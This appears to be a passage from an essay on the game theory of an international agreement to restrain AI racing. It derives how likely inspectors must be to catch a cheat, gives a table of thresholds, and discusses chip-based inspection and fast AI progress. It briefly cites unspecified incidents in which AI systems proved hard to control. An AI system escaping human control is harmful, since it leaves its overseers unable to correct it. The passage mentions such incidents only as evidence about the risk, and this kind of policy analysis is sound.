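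Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show how good the checks need to be. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. Suppose that a state which cheats without being caught gets V, and that if its rival catches it in time, both sides race and get 1. With a chance *d* of being caught, cheating is worth V × (1 − d) + d. A state will keep the agreement if this is less than 10, or

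d > (V − 10) / (V − 1).

| Value of racing alone | Chance of catching a cheat needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 12 | 18% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Inspectors who catch one cheat in five are good enough if governments think the first to cross the threshold gains only a modest advantage, but even excellent inspectors may fail if governments think the advantage is decisive. That belief therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, as well as making the race more dangerous. Faster AI progress also makes an agreement harder to keep. An inspector who needs three months to confirm a breach can protect an agreement against slow cheating, but if AI progress is ten times faster than today, the cheat will have made two and a half years of progress at the present rate before anyone responds.

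Fear of losing control, by contrast, reduces the incentive to cheat. If cheating is equally likely to bring a prize worth 100 or a disaster worth −100, its average value is zero, and restraint is the better choice even without inspections. Evidence that AI systems are hard to control, such as the incidents of the summer, may therefore do more for an agreement than better inspections, as long as both governments accept that evidence.

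Inspectors could start with chips and data centres, which are large and need a great deal of electricity. They would have more trouble detecting better algorithms. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, needs no new chips, so one side could pull ahead even if both complied with an agreement that only limited the number of chips. Inspectors would also have to see what the chips were being used for, and neither government has yet agreed to let the other do that.
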